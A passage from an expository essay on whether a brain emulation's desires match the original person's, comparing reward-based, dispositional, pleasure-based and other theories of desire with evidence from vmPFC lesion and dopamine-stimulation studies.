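This emulation would pass a test that used only successful dances. The numbers also apply only if every outcome is equally unexpected. If Juan had been certain of the smile, it would have produced no prediction error, although he would still have wanted the approval.

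The same problem arises with money, as in the earlier example of someone who wants it for a daughter's education. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that such instrumental desires come from a desire for something else and a belief about how to get it. Cues that predict a reward can also trigger the learning signal, so the emulation's response to money could match the person's even if the emulation wanted the money for a different purpose.

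Which signal to match is also disputed. Pober describes Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, but she tries them to be polite and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory ties desire to the reward received. It therefore implies that Homer did not want the bar itself, only a taste he wrongly believed it would give him, and that Marge already wanted something that frogs' legs turned out to provide. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge did not want frogs' legs until she had tried them.

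Pober's main argument is that a desire has to motivate someone before they get what they want, and at that point only the expected reward can have changed. Pober therefore identifies a desire with the state in which cues for something raise the expected reward. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this idea because expectations are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that they have not shown why a desire can't also represent how things will be.

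On Arpaly and Schroeder's original theory, the most important responses to compare between a person and their emulation are those to outcomes, while on Pober's version they are those to cues. The two kinds of response can differ in addiction, because addicts' reward systems predict more reward from the drug than it delivers. Suppose a smoker's emulation gets the same reward from nicotine as the smoker did but no longer overestimates it. On the original theory its desires have not changed, but on Pober's it wants cigarettes less.

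### Objections to the reward theory

The theory implies that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or doing anything to bring about better weather, as long as representations of sunshine drove its learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this can be hard to accept. Schroeder's reply relies on the first step of the argument. If science discovers what desires are, desires may turn out to be separable from their most familiar effects.

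The opposite objection is that some beings might want things without having a reward system. An alien might protect its young and grieve when they die, but have no dopamine. The theory can accommodate this alien because it defines a reward system by its function, which another chemical could perform. The same reply applies to an emulation, which has only simulated dopamine.

An alien that never learned from rewards would be a harder case for the theory. A defender could say that the alien has some other state with similar effects, and that intuitions about aliens are a poor guide to what human desires are. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory less attractive as an account of wanting in general.

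A similar case could arise with an emulation if its operators froze its synapses for an afternoon, so that it could still talk and choose but not learn. On a strict reading of the theory, nothing would be a reward for it, and it would want nothing until they switched learning back on. That seems wrong. The best answer is probably that the connections behind its desires would still be there, as they are in a person under anaesthetic, and only their effect on learning would be blocked. This answer would not work for an emulation built without learning, as CerebroSim was.

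The second and third steps also depend on neuroscience that could change. Pober acknowledges that researchers have questioned whether the brain structures Schroeder names compute reward. If those structures do not, some other circuit might fit the theory, but recordings from the ventral striatum would not be recordings of desire.

### Pleasure and judgements of what is good

On a pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it does not. Galen Strawson supports this theory by arguing that some beings could feel but not act, perhaps including people with certain brain injuries, and that they would still seem to want what would please them.

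The significance of a match in dopamine signals then depends on where pleasure comes from. Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine by the reward system, and that these episodes are desires. If she is right, a match in dopamine signals would be a match in desires. But the rat experiments that separate wanting from liking count against her view. If pleasure depends on other circuits, an emulation could match the person's dopamine signals perfectly without enjoying anything.

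Other philosophers connect desire with goodness. In the simplest version, to desire something is to believe it is good. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie propose instead that a desired thing appears good, much as a face can look familiar. Someone can believe that exercise is good, after all, without feeling drawn to it. On Stampe and Oddie's view, a vmPFC signal would be important if it helped produce that appearance. On the simpler view, testers might learn more by asking the emulation what it believed. Both views have trouble explaining animals' desires, since rats want to get away from cats but probably have no idea of goodness.

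According to holistic theories, a creature has a desire if it has enough of the usual features, such as acting, enjoying and paying attention, but no single feature is essential. A value signal would then be useful mainly as evidence of those features.

### Choices after damage to the vmPFC

Experiments can show whether value signals help produce choices, though they can't settle what the word "desire" should mean. The fMRI studies show only that the signals correlate with choices. Stronger evidence comes from people with brain damage.

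In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked people to choose between pairs of foods, colours and famous people. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex more often made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows, 2012) found the same problem in choices between fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies. It compared 15 patients with 8 people who had other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. The patients judged ages, line lengths and shades of blue about as well as the others and took no longer to decide, so their problem was not general confusion.

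Camille, Griffiths and colleagues used a test of consistent choice from economics in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (2011). Suppose you choose two apples and a juice when you could have had one apple and two juices. If you later choose the second bundle when the first is cheaper, no fixed set of values can explain both choices. People with vmPFC damage were more likely to make such conflicting choices.

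These results could mean that the patients no longer choose by value, or that their values fluctuate from one choice to the next. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, separated the two possibilities by repeating each choice 15 times. If a person always chooses from some consistent ranking, but the ranking can vary, then for any three items

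P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

To be consistent, someone who picks sailing over a concert 80% of the time, and the concert over a meal 80% of the time, must pick sailing over the meal at least 60% of the time. Thirteen patients with vmPFC damage made choices among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. None of the 39 tests of this rule showed a significant violation, although a few healthy people did violate it. In a model of choices and response times, the patients showed more random variation than either comparison group.

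A person who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass this test, which weakens it as evidence. The patients evidently did not choose at random, since they chose some items over others in all 15 repetitions. Most likely, they still had preferences but applied them less reliably.

That makes it doubtful that the vmPFC signal is a necessary part of every preference. However, *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) points out that most patients in such studies have damage on only one side of the brain, so the other side may have compensated. The review also finds little evidence that vmPFC damage stops people from enjoying rewards. Such damage reduces how much a larger reward speeds up eye movements, but damage to the ventral striatum and the neighbouring pallidum can stop reward from affecting effort at all. The striatum may therefore matter more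 than the vmPFC for turning value into action.

Some of the clearest changes after vmPFC damage involve other people. Messimeris and colleagues describe patients who gave less money to strangers, including those who were suffering. A fault in an emulation's vmPFC might therefore make the emulation less generous but barely change its taste in chocolate.

### Betting during stimulation of the dopamine system

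Surgeons sometimes treat severe headaches by implanting electrodes in the ventral tegmental area, which sends dopamine to the accumbens. In *Stimulation of the human ventral tegmental area increases strategic betting*, Hirschbichler, Lagrata and colleagues (2026) tested such patients with the stimulation on and off. The patients learned which of two options was more likely to win money, chose one, and then bet on whether they would win. The better option changed from time to time.

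The stimulation was meant to inhibit the region, but it did not affect learning. It did change the bets. Healthy people tend to bet roughly what they bet last time, and stimulation weakened this habit. The patients' bets also followed the value of their chosen option more closely. Hirschbichler and colleagues suggest that dopamine normally helps reward-driven behaviour persist.

The reward theory does not easily explain the lack of an effect on learning, because it treats this region as part of the system that produces the learning signal. But the stimulation may have disrupted the signal only partly, or the patients may have learned the task in another way. The same group had earlier given 11 patients a simpler gambling task. *Ventral tegmental deep brain stimulation does not influence risk-taking behaviour* (Hirschbichler, Lagrata and colleagues, 2023) reports that stimulation had no significant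 effect on how often the patients took the riskier gamble (p = 0.62) or how long they deliberated (p = 0.13).

Damage to the cortex can have a similar effect on betting. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) found that 17 people with medial prefrontal damage on one side and one person with vmPFC damage on both made less biased bets than healthy people. *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing* (Heldmann, Berding and colleagues, 2012) found that stimulating the accumbens itself made one man's gambling more careful, though a single patient is very limited evidence.

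Together, these studies suggest that the reward system influences what people do, often by changing how steadily or boldly they act on their values. If an emulation learned as fast as the original but placed more sensible bets, the error might therefore be in its dopamine system.

### Two test cases

Suppose a person loved sailing. One emulation of them has the same reward signals, including their connection to sailing, but no longer chooses to sail. Another still chooses to sail, but sailing no longer drives its learning signal.

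| Theory | Signals preserved, choices altered | Choices preserved, signals altered |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | It still wants to sail | It no longer wants to sail for its own sake |
| Dispositional | It no longer wants to sail, unless a belief or stronger desire explains its choices | It still wants to sail |
| Pleasure-based | It wants to sail if the prospect still pleases it | It may want to sail, but only if the prospect still pleases it |
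| Judgement-based | It wants to sail if it still judges sailing good | It may want to sail, but only if it still judges sailing good |
| Holistic | It may want to sail if enough other signs of desire remain | It probably wants to sail, since most signs of desire could remain |

The theories disagree less once testers ask why the choices or signals changed. In the first case, the emulation might have stopped choosing to sail because it believes a simulated sea is not worth sailing on. Even a dispositional theorist could then say that its belief had changed but that it still wanted to sail on a real sea. Testers could offer it control of a real boat and see whether it accepted.

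In the second case, the choices might be habits. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions* (2017) describes patients with vmPFC damage who learned actions that earned them food. After eating their fill of one food, they kept choosing the action that earned it, although they rated the food's pleasantness as healthy people did. A pleasure-based theory implies that they no longer wanted that food much. The dispositional theory implies the same if they would only have repeated the learned action and not tried another way to get the food. Testers could likewise check whether the emulation only books its usual trip or also accepts a friend's invitation to sail somewhere new.

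The difference between the theories could also shrink over time. If sailing no longer counts as a reward, each trip should weaken the emulation's tendency to choose it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.2 and no reward from the trips, the learned value of sailing would fall to about 11% of its original level after ten trips (0.8¹⁰). So an emulation that passed a test of its choices in the first week might have stopped sailing by the end of the summer.
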